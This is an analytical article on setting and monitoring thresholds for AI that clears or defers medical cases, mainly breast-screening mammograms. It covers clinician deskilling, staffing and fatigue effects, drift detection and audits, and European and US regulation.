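Regular use of AI might also make clinicians worse at working without it. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths during the examination. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI.

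The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is worrying, particularly because all 19 doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods or, within the second period, to colonoscopy with or without AI. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The association remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

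Even if the loss is real, it has to be weighed against the benefit of using the AI. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that saw both this gain and the Polish loss would still find adenomas in more patients than before it adopted AI, provided it used the AI in at least 30% of colonoscopies. The loss would matter most in a hospital that used the AI only occasionally, or whose system failed for weeks.

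Deferral might affect skill differently from the colonoscopy AI, which helps with every examination, so doctors can come to rely on it to notice abnormalities. A radiologist who reads deferred mammograms with the AI's opinion hidden still has to search each image unaided. She gets more practice with difficult cases than before, but loses practice with ordinary normal mammograms. If the AI broke down, radiologists would have to read the full list again, and after years of reading only deferred cases they might read it slowly and recall too many healthy women.

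Trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. Inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in the mammography experiments, and a trainee who learned only from deferred cases would see few of the plainly normal mammograms needed to learn what healthy variation looks like. Training programmes could give them complete, unsorted lists of archived cases to read without AI, which would take trainees' time but wouldn't delay any patient's result.

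## How should the threshold depend on clinicians' workload?

The mammography example counts a read as 0.05 times as bad as a needless recall, whether the radiologist has a free afternoon or 300 examinations waiting. In a real department, radiologists can run out of time for reads, deferred cases can delay one another, and readers may get tired. A threshold set without considering these effects can be badly wrong on a busy day.

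### When reads run out

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a day and forbids automatic recall, so the AI must either clear each woman or send her to a reader. Before counting the reader's time, the benefit of a read is the harm it prevents minus the harm from the false alarms it adds, or psM − (1 − p)(1 − t)F. The table ranks hypothetical groups of women by that benefit, using the example's values.

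| Risk of cancer | Women | Benefit of a read | Reads used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 7.97 | 40 |
| 2% | 60 | 1.57 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.37 | 200 |
| 0.2% | 150 | 0.13 | 350 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 0.05 | 500 |
| 0.05% | 200 | 0.01 | 700 |
| 0.02% | 300 | −0.01 | 1,000 |

When reads are limited, the best policy is to start with the cases where a read has the most benefit and work down until the reads run out. The benefit of the last read then replaces k in the formula for the clearing threshold. With 430 reads, the last one goes to a woman with a 0.1% risk and has a benefit of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.10%, as before. With 250 reads, the last one has a benefit of 0.13, and the threshold is (0.13 + 0.03)/80.03, or 0.20%. With 150 reads, the threshold is 0.50%.

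Cutting the number of reads from 430 to 250 causes a daily loss equivalent to 17 needless recalls. Readers would also find about 0.22 fewer cancers a day, or one fewer every four or five days.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general version of this rule. Each case should go to the decision-maker with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price" for that decision-maker's time. With one AI and one reader, the reader gets the cases where the reader's advantage over the AI is largest, which may not be the cases where the AI is least certain. In the earlier example, the reader should take mammograms of dense breasts last, although the AI was least confident about them.

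Nobody knows the day's shadow price in the morning. Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running count that rises when a decision-maker gets more than its target share of cases and falls when it gets less. They also found that assigning 100 cases at a time worked slightly better than assigning each case on arrival. Batches suit screening, because a mammogram can wait a few hours while the programme ranks the whole day's list. But their method also learns each decision-maker's strengths from the true answers, which it receives straight after each decision or batch, whereas a screening programme may wait three years for those answers.

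Most departments have several readers with different strengths and hours. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, use one model to estimate the chance that the AI is right on each case and another to estimate the same for each expert. A solver then looks for the best way to assign the whole batch, weighting errors by their seriousness and giving each expert a set number of cases. Those numbers are used only in this last step, so a department could change them every morning without retraining anything.

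In tests on artificial bank-account applications, some fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It did better than an earlier method in five of six scenarios. The earlier method sent each case to its first choice of expert until that expert was full, so it could use up an expert's time on cases that hardly needed it. The earlier method also modelled each expert separately, so the tests can't show how much of the gain came from planning the batch as a whole. The tests also didn't cover a staff shortage, because the AI decided only about a tenth of the cases in every scenario.

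Capacity is better measured in minutes than in reads. Radiologists in PRAIM read examinations tagged normal faster than the others, so clearing these examinations, which made up 57% of the list, would save only about 43% of the reading time. A department should therefore rank cases by benefit per minute. A case with a benefit of 0.37 that takes two minutes should come after one with a benefit of 0.13 that takes 30 seconds. The remaining cases may also be harder work without normal ones among them. *Radiologist burnout* notes that the many normal examinations in screening help radiologists recalibrate and remember normal anatomy.

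### When deferred cases wait

A department can have enough capacity to read every case and still read cases too late. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its read is 1/(20 − a) hours, where a is the average number of arrivals an hour. The mean time is 12 minutes at 15 arrivals an hour and 60 minutes at 19.

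A deferred case also delays the cases behind it. At 15 arrivals an hour, one more case adds an average of 48 minutes to patients' total waiting time, 12 for that patient and 36 for others. At 19 arrivals an hour, it adds 20 hours, 19 of them for other patients. A rule that counts only the deferred patient's own wait will defer far too many cases when the department is nearly full.

An extra hour hardly matters for a screening mammogram, but it could matter a great deal for an emergency scan waiting for the same radiologist. Reading urgent cases first mostly solves this problem. If 2 of the 19 cases arriving each hour are urgent, the mean time for urgent cases falls from 60 minutes to about 6, while the mean for routine cases rises only to 66.

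This helps only if a person or program recognises the urgent cases. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models departments that use several AI systems to move suspicious scans up the list. Patients with the conditions these systems detect are diagnosed sooner, but patients with other conditions wait longer. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) describes a list that mixes CT scans, which an AI checks for blood clots in the lungs, with chest X-rays and other studies that the AI doesn't analyse. A patient with a pneumothorax on one of those X-rays would wait behind every scan the AI had flagged, including its false alarms.

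The threshold can also change with the length of the queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which is about reviewing harmful online posts, proposes a rule that weighs the expected loss from relying on the AI against the congestion that one more review would cause. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule of this kind for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The model answers a question itself if its accuracy at that level of confidence is above a threshold, which falls as the queue grows.

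In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives in every round, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one. If no more questions were coming, the model should answer alone when its chance of being right is above 69% with an empty queue, or above 27% with five questions waiting. A 27% threshold would be far too low for cancer, where the penalty for an error would be thousands of times that for a review, but a hospital can do the same calculation with its own penalties.

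### Do readers get worse during a shift?

Suppose fatigue lowers the reader's sensitivity in the mammography example from 0.8 to 0.6 and specificity from 0.97 to 0.94. The clearing threshold rises from 0.10% to (0.05 + 0.06)/(60 + 0.06), or about 0.18%.

Moving the threshold removes little of the loss that fatigue adds. For a woman with a 0.15% risk, the expected loss is 0.17 with a tired reader. Having the AI clear her lowers it to 0.15, but a fresh reader would lower it to 0.11. A woman with a 0.5% risk should have a read whether the reader is tired or fresh, and a fresh reader lowers her expected loss from 0.31 to 0.18. Giving the reader a rest is therefore much better than clearing more women, if the department can manage it.

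This example assumes severe fatigue. One of the largest studies of how workload affects accuracy, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* (2018), covered 2.9 million examinations read remotely by one company's radiologists. Reviewers found 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15% of examinations. Errors were most common between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

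The gap between 119 and 68 examinations is weak evidence that busy radiologists are more error-prone, because it is almost exactly what would happen if workload had no effect on the risk per examination. A shift with 120 examinations has twice as many chances of an error as one with 60, so shifts with errors will be busier than average even if every examination carries the same risk. Shift volume had a standard deviation of 60, so with a constant risk per examination, shifts with an error should average about 121 examinations (the mean plus the variance divided by the mean). The timing of errors is more suggestive, but the number of errors in any hour also depends on how many examinations radiologists read in that hour.

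*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by counting errors per 1,000 examinations. At an American teaching hospital, specialists in brain and spine imaging made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 on shifts with 19 or fewer examinations and 3.03 on shifts with 67 to 90. The rate on the busier shifts was 2.3 times as high, or 1.7 more errors per 1,000 examinations. The paper calls this "226% higher", but the increase is 126%. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that best separated the groups in the same data they used to measure the difference. They also didn't adjust for shift length or the difficulty of the scans.

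Differences between day and night are less consistent. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%. In the emergency department described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected no more reports at night than by day, perhaps because night staff had 20 reports an hour to write, compared with 26 by day. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant difference in accuracy between shifts, although average workload rose by almost half from each shift to the next.

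For breast screening, the best evidence points in the opposite direction from the example. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 English readers who examined the mammograms of more than a million women. The table shows how their reading changed as they went longer without a break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position since the last break | Recall rate | Mean time per examination |
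|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Cancer detection didn't fall significantly, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers become more accurate overall and should choose their own breaks. But the result doesn't rule out a modest loss. Compounded over 200 examinations, their estimate for each five further examinations gives about 8% fewer cancers found, with a range from 21% fewer to 3% more. Over 100 examinations it gives 4% fewer, close to the 5% that an earlier Norwegian study found.

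Even that loss wouldn't justify clearing more women. If a reader's sensitivity in the example fell by 8%, to 0.74, and specificity rose from 0.97 to 0.984, in line with the lower recall rate, the clearing threshold would drop from 0.10% to 0.09%.

These readers could stop when they felt tired. They might do worse on a day when they had to finish a long list, and the study can't show by how much. Until a programme has measured such a decline among its own readers, it has little reason to adjust its threshold for fatigue.

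### FALCON and simulated fatigue

Most research on learning to defer assumes that the human's accuracy never changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that drops this assumption. The human's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases the human has already read in the session. It rises to a peak while the reader warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

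**accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(g(n − m)))**

Here base is the lowest accuracy, m is the number of cases at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to base, and g is the steepness of the fall. With a peak of 100%, a base of 70%, g = 0.1 and m = 37.5, accuracy is 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

Under this model, deferring a case makes the human less accurate on later ones, so the best choice for one case depends on the cases that may follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the session as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next and a running total must stay within limits. The situation consists of the current image and n, which rises by one with each deferral and stays the same when the AI decides. The system earns a point for each correct answer and must keep the number of deferrals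 between a minimum and a maximum.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. If it defers too often, a penalty on deferral increases until it defers less. If it defers too rarely, another penalty makes it defer more. The first penalty works like the shadow price of a read. The table compares FALCON with the best of four earlier methods, using accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

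| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Human colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Mouse bone | 84.6% | 86.1% |

When every method was trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON's lead on the everyday photographs grew from 0.8 points if the human barely tired to 5.0 points if their accuracy collapsed quickly.

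All of these tests used a computer-simulated human whose error rate depended only on n, so every image was equally hard for it. On the colon images, the simulated experts' accuracy started at 80% to 90%, peaked at 90% to 100% and could fall to between 60% and 70% within a session of 100 images. The English screening data show no drop that steep.

Another test used a published curve from radiologists reading mammograms, in which correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat the other methods, but this was still a simulation that applied the radiologists' curve to the colon images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on simulated humans and treated every case as equally tiring. In FALCON, accuracy also recovers only between sessions, so the method can't give the reader a break. A hospital can give a tired radiologist a break, and can often leave a routine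 case until the morning.

### Busy days and overconfident models

When readers are scarce, the AI decides more cases alone, so a model that misjudges its own reliability does more damage. Suppose the model in the capacity example understates every risk threefold. It still ranks the women correctly, so with 250 reads a day the programme sends the right women to readers. But the programme detects about 0.67 fewer cancers a day because of the shortage, and it estimates the loss at only 0.22. It will therefore underestimate the benefit of hiring more readers.

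If the confidence score can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, the programme also chooses the wrong cases to defer. Saketos and colleagues measured a language model's confidence by how many of 20 answers to the same question agreed. On medical exam questions, agreement was nearly useless for predicting accuracy. Below 100% agreement, accuracy barely changed with the level of agreement, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time. The study measured each rule's *regret*, which is its extra loss compared with a rule that knows the model's true accuracy at each level of agreement. A rule that accounted for the queue but treated agreement as the true chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best method.

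Their method learns that accuracy from the experts' answers, which it gets only when it defers. If the model does well on early cases by luck, the system stops deferring and never gets the answers that would correct its estimate. To prevent this, the method assumes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the answers so far, so it defers more until it has enough evidence. A busy department gets less of this evidence because the AI keeps more cases. In screening, the evidence would also accumulate far more slowly because cancer is rare.

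Staff shortages may also coincide with distribution shift. An epidemic can fill a hospital with patients unlike those in the model's training data and keep some radiologists at home. A threshold based on workload alone would then defer the fewest cases when the model's scores are least reliable.

Alves and colleagues point out a related problem with joint training, which makes the AI specialise in the cases it will normally keep. It performs worst on the cases it would normally defer, but it has to decide those cases when staff are absent. A department whose staffing varies should therefore use an AI trained on every kind of case, even if joint training gives better results when staffing is normal.

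### Should a patient's risk depend on staffing?

The main objection to a moving threshold is that it turns understaffing into hidden risk for patients. A woman with a 0.15% risk gets a read on a day with 430 reads but not on a day with 250, and nobody tells her why. Because no backlog builds up and no result is late, managers think the department is coping. *Leadership and management in quality radiology* argues that more work with the same resources must harm something else, such as accuracy or waiting times, and that radiologists have to convince managers of this. A moving threshold would hide the shortage and deprive them of their evidence.

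A fixed threshold doesn't remove the risk, however. If 430 women need a read and the radiologists have time for 250, either 180 women wait or the radiologists rush. Rushed reading can also miss cancers, and it is harder to detect than a change in a recorded threshold. The objection is therefore strongest against a threshold that moves without limits or without anyone noticing, and a programme can prevent both.

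A screening programme can set a ceiling on the risk at which the AI may clear a woman, however busy clinicians are. For the programme described earlier, whose members disagreed about the harm of a missed cancer, a ceiling of 0.20% would make sense because they would all agree that a woman above it needs a clinician's read. The ceiling should apply to a cautious estimate of risk, such as the upper confidence limit for her score band. Otherwise, an overconfident model could underestimate her risk and clear her when her true risk is above the ceiling.

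The programme can also delay reads that aren't urgent. If the harm of a missed cancer builds up evenly over the three years until the next invitation, a week's delay would do less than 1% of that harm. For a woman with a 0.2% risk, waiting a week would lose about 0.001, while clearing her without a read would lose 0.13. Some cancers grow faster than this assumes, but the loss from waiting would have to be about a hundred times larger to match the loss from clearing her. Many women might also prefer waiting to being cleared without a read, given how strongly the Australians in Pearce and colleagues' survey disliked clearing without a specialist.

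Delay works for a bad week but not for a permanent shortage. If the department is 180 reads short every day, it will have 3,600 mammograms waiting after 20 working days, more than 14 days' work. Delay also won't work for a possible pneumothorax, which needs another radiologist immediately, perhaps at another hospital.

If the threshold does move, the programme should record the change and report how many women the AI cleared only because of the shortage. In the example, that would be 180 women a day. Readers would have found about 0.22 cancers a day among them, or about 56 over 250 working days.

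By the same figures, another 180 reads a day would bring as much benefit as avoiding 17 needless recalls and cost the equivalent of 9, so this programme should hire more readers instead of raising its threshold. Programmes that adopt automatic clearing will be tempted to cut staff by as much as the AI reduces the work. A department that did so after a workload reduction like AITIC's 63.6% would have no spare reading capacity when a radiologist fell ill or the AI began to defer more cases.

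## How can a hospital check that the threshold is still safe?

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody adjusts it, because scanners, patients and readers change. Google's study of its mammography AI in the NHS, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, is the clearest example so far. Christopher Kelly and colleagues used mammograms from 2016 to set a threshold for each of two London screening services. Between November 2023 and February 2024, the AI scored 9,266 new examinations at 12 sites and recommended recall for women who scored above their service's threshold. Nobody acted on its recommendations, and two readers assessed every woman's mammograms as usual.

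### Too many recalls in London

After about two weeks, the team compared the AI's recall rate with the first reader's and raised the thresholds.

| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, before the reset | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, before the reset | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, after the reset | 10% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader, and to cause less than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. At Service 1, the AI only just met the recall limit, partly because the first readers had begun to recall more women. One reset wasn't enough at Service 2, where the AI still recalled over 5 percentage points more women than the first reader.

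The AI's AUROC for telling breasts with cancer from healthy ones was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. Its scores had moved upwards but still ranked the breasts well, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would not have noticed the shift. The new AUROC is less reliable than it looks, though, because it is based on 73 cancers that readers found at the time, and any cancer that everyone missed was counted as a healthy breast.

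New scanners probably explain part of the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the patient mix and a rise in readers' specificity over the eight years. If a service replaced its scanners one at a time, its AI recall rate would rise gradually over months. A separate threshold for each scanner model would handle this better than repeatedly resetting a shared one.

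Over-calling also reduces the time AI saves. In a simulation on the older data, replacing the second reader with the AI cut initial reads by 46.4% but increased arbitration reads by 60.3%. The team counted an arbitration read as five ordinary reads, so total reading time fell by only 32.1%. If the AI had recalled 12% of women instead of 6.5%, and each additional recall had led to one more arbitration read, the saving would have shrunk to about 21%.

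With automatic clearing, a downward shift in scores would be more dangerous than an upward one. An upward shift would cause extra reads but little harm, because the AI would clear fewer women. After a downward shift, the AI would clear more women, and staff might mistake the lower workload for an improvement.

### Why misses stay hidden

A rise in false alarms shows up quickly because they are common. Service 1 screened 1,358 women before the reset, and the AI flagged about 153. At the 6.5% rate from the older data, it would have flagged about 88, give or take 18, so two weeks were enough to show that something had changed.

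Misses are much rarer. Readers at service 1 found only 23 cancers in the whole study. If the AI's true sensitivity were 91%, an estimate based on 23 cancers could fall between about 79% and 100% by chance.

Many missed cancers also take years to appear, so in the first months a hospital can measure the AI's sensitivity only for cancers found at screening. In the older data, that sensitivity was 91.3%, but it was 54.1% when the count included every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. First readers' sensitivity was 43.7% by the 39-month measure, and many of the later cancers would have been invisible at the time of screening.

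If the AI clears mammograms automatically and no reader looks at them, screening can find cancer only in women whose mammograms the AI deferred. The AI's sensitivity for cancers found at screening is then 100% by definition, so that figure is useless for checking the threshold.

A rising detection rate can hide misses too. In the simulation, one reader with the AI found 231 cancers that two readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had found, 35 of which were invasive or high-grade. The total number of cancers detected would show a large improvement without revealing those 40 misses.

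### Auditing the cleared cases

A hospital can look for misses directly by having people read some of the cleared mammograms. If it re-reads n randomly chosen ones and finds no cancer, it can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n, by the formula given earlier for error-free cases. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would have to re-read about 3,000 mammograms and find no cancer in any of them.

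A programme with half the permitted rate would usually fail that audit, but a larger one can tolerate a few cancers.

| Most cancers the audit may find | Re-reads needed to show a rate below 0.10% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts the audit. If it began with 3,000 re-reads and added more after each failure, it would pass too easily.

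The re-reader can also miss cancers. Radiologists caught 63% of the cancers that Mirai would have cleared. If re-readers do the same, 3,000 re-reads that find no cancer show only that the true rate of cancer among cleared mammograms is below about 0.16%. Lowering that limit to 0.10% takes nearly 4,800 such re-reads. People may also look less carefully at a mammogram they know the AI has cleared, so a programme should mix the audit cases into the ordinary reading list without marking them.

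Audits take much less reading time than clearing saves. Suppose a service screens 25,000 women a year and clears 15,000 of them, which saves 30,000 reads at two reads each. Auditing 3,000 of those mammograms with one read each would use a tenth of the reads saved, or about 33 hours at PRAIM's figure of 39 seconds per read.

The main weakness of a random audit is that it is slow. At 250 re-reads a month and a true rate of 0.05%, it would find about one cancer every eight months. If the rate tripled, it would find one about every three months, and the hospital could need a year or more to be sure that the rate had changed. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off would find more cancers per read, but the hospital would have to weight the results to match the full list. Some re-reads should still go to the lowest scores, because the model may have made confident errors there.

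### Faster and slower checks

In *silent running*, which Google used in London, the AI scores every case but has no influence on care. Since people still read every case, the hospital can audit the AI on a large sample without extra readings. If the AI would have cleared 5,500 of the 9,266 women, and readers had found no cancer among them, the upper limit on visible misses would have been about 0.05% after two months. Silent running saves no work, so it makes most sense before launch and again after a new scanner or software version.

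A *drift alarm* compares the current week's scores with past ones. It can react within a day, because the London AI finished a typical examination 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human read came two days later. But weekly results vary by chance, especially in small services. If a service screens 500 women a week and usually clears 60% of them, chance will move that share between about 56% and 64%. A jump to 70% would be noticeable in the first week, but a drift to 62% would take months to confirm. Recall rates vary proportionally more, with a true rate of 5% ranging between about 3% and 7%. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly swings in both the AI's results and the readers', and suggest pooling several weeks in a rolling window.

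Too many alarms can be as bad as too few, because staff will learn to ignore them. If a hospital tracks ten measures a week and sets limits that each will cross by chance one time in 20, it will get about 26 false alarms a year. Setting the limits at three standard deviations would cut that to one or two. An alarm also can't show whether a change is dangerous, and none will go off if the AI gives low scores to a handful of unusual tumours.

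*Registry linkage* matches all cleared women to later cancer diagnoses and catches cancers that a re-reader would have overlooked. But the three-year follow-up for women screened in 2027 ends in 2030, and the software may have changed more than once by then. The records also need checking. Some local databases in Google's study were missing interval cancers, so the team had to add known cases to match the rate in a national system.

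| Check | What it can catch | Time needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm | shifts in scores, scanners or patients | days to weeks | errors that barely change the scores overall |
| Silent running | false alarms, and cancers that only readers catch | weeks to months | cancers that readers miss too |
| Random audit | visible cancers among cleared women | months to years | cancers that the re-reader misses |
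| Registry linkage | cancers diagnosed after clearing | three years or more | the effect of recent changes |

The checks are most useful together. A drift alarm could trigger an immediate audit of the affected scanner, and the AI would clear nobody imaged on it during the audit. If the audit found a problem, the hospital could double read the stored mammograms that the AI had cleared. For a service that clears 300 women a week, double reading the last 12 weeks' mammograms would take about 78 hours. If the harm of a missed cancer builds up evenly over three years, finding it within three months avoids at least eleven-twelfths of the harm. After a reset, the hospital also has to recalibrate or rerun any conformal procedure, since both depend on the old scores.

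### Checking each group of patients

A single threshold can be safer for some groups than for others. Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with first readers by age, ethnicity, breast density and local deprivation, and found no worrying pattern. The model somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at higher thresholds than the study used. When the AI clears cases automatically, overestimating a group's risk only sends more of its cases to human readers. It is more worrying if the model underestimates a group's risk, because it would then clear that group at a higher true risk than everyone else.

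Such groups are hard to find when they are small. For women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points below the first reader's, a difference of one cancer out of 21. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring a group's sensitivity to within 5 points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. They put this at 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate of screen-detected cancers in their own data it would take 20,000 to 26,000. A service that screens 25,000 women a year would need 16 to 21 years to examine that many from a group that makes up 5% of them. Twenty such services could do it together in about a year if they all recorded the same information.

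NHS ethnicity data are incomplete, and the study excluded women who had no later screen to confirm a normal result. That exclusion may have removed women who find it hard to attend screening, so the evidence may leave out the groups most likely to be overlooked.

An audit can partly make up for this by sampling as many women from small groups as from large ones. If there is still too little data to show that clearing is safe for a group, its members should keep going to a reader, which adds little work because the group is small.

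### What European law requires

European device rules already allow some cases to go unread by a clinician. Oxipit's *ChestLink* received clearance in 2022 to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, as *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported. Vara's certification covers reports on normal screening mammograms in 32 European countries, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

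The EU's AI Act will add a duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

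Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to check every medical decision, although it normally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore arguably oversee automatic clearing through audits, alarms and the power to switch the system off.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the burden of addressing automation bias on makers, when a system's design and the context of its use also cause the bias. A maker can print a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many mammograms a radiologist must read in a morning.

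These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets that start date for AI in regulated products. This is a year later than before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Technical standards are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

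A system already on the market in August 2028 will have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether a new threshold would count as a significant change, but if it did, a manufacturer might hesitate to correct a bad one.

The oversight duty could also change before it applies. The amending law lets the Commission limit it where device law gives at least equal protection. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had lobbied to handle everything through device law, but medical devices got no exemption. Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in September that a separate reform of device law, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could take medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The European Parliament was due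 to vote on the reform in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026).

### The United States and England

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates software that directly analyses medical images as a device, according to a researcher discussing the agency's updated guidance in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. In April 2026, the FDA also refused a petition to exempt four types of radiology AI from review before sale, reasoning that clearance for one device doesn't prove that a company can develop the next one properly (AuntMinnie, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

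The FDA has authorised LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and which the consultancy IntuitionLabs describes as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. But Vara's certification seems to have no American counterpart. Even the two chest X-ray systems that received the FDA's "breakthrough" status this year write drafts for a radiologist to review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

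In the United States, FDA guidance since December 2024 has let a manufacturer seek advance approval for a plan of future updates. IntuitionLabs reports that by 2025 about a tenth of new AI clearances included such a plan. A plan could state how far a threshold may move and what evidence a move requires, so that a hospital in the London services' position wouldn't have to wait for a new review.

England's breast screening programme requires two human readers, so replacing even just the second reader with an AI would require a change in national guidelines.

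### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI output before acting on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't be relied on to protect patients. The paper describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means extra paperwork, and the doctor may be liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right.

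An article in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), is just as critical, arguing that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to a cursory approval. The investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel go further, arguing that human involvement may make results worse because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* contrasts this view with a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted final authority over AI recommendations and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions alone.

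The survey shows that doctors would resist the change, but it isn't evidence about patients' safety, and doctors have an obvious interest in the answer. A better reason to keep people involved is the early evidence in *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) that AI systems improve decisions when clinicians can interpret their output. The Khoslas and Emanuel have some evidence too. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use it on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice.

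The London study suggests a stronger argument for keeping human readers, which is that their decisions can reveal a wrong threshold. Google's AI was more sensitive than the first reader on the older data and had an AUROC of 0.98 on the new data, yet its thresholds were wrong from the first day. The team found out because people were reading the same mammograms and recalling far fewer women. Without those readers, the team might have mistaken the AI's high recall rate for greater sensitivity.

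Independent readers provide a better check than clinicians who approve an AI's answer after seeing it, because experiments on automation bias found that those clinicians are easily misled. A radiologist who reads a deferred mammogram without the AI's opinion, or re-reads a cleared one without knowing that the AI cleared it, gives the hospital a separate judgment to compare with the AI's. A few thousand such reads probably protect patients better than having a clinician sign every normal report.

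Hospitals can also measure how many of the AI's misses reviewers catch. Suppose a hospital adds 50 archived mammograms, each with a cancer that the AI scored low, to the list that radiologists approve. If the radiologists catch 30, their sensitivity to the AI's misses is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 74%. In PRAIM, full review added one cancer for about every 5,800 examinations tagged normal, which gives a rough idea of its benefit in practice.

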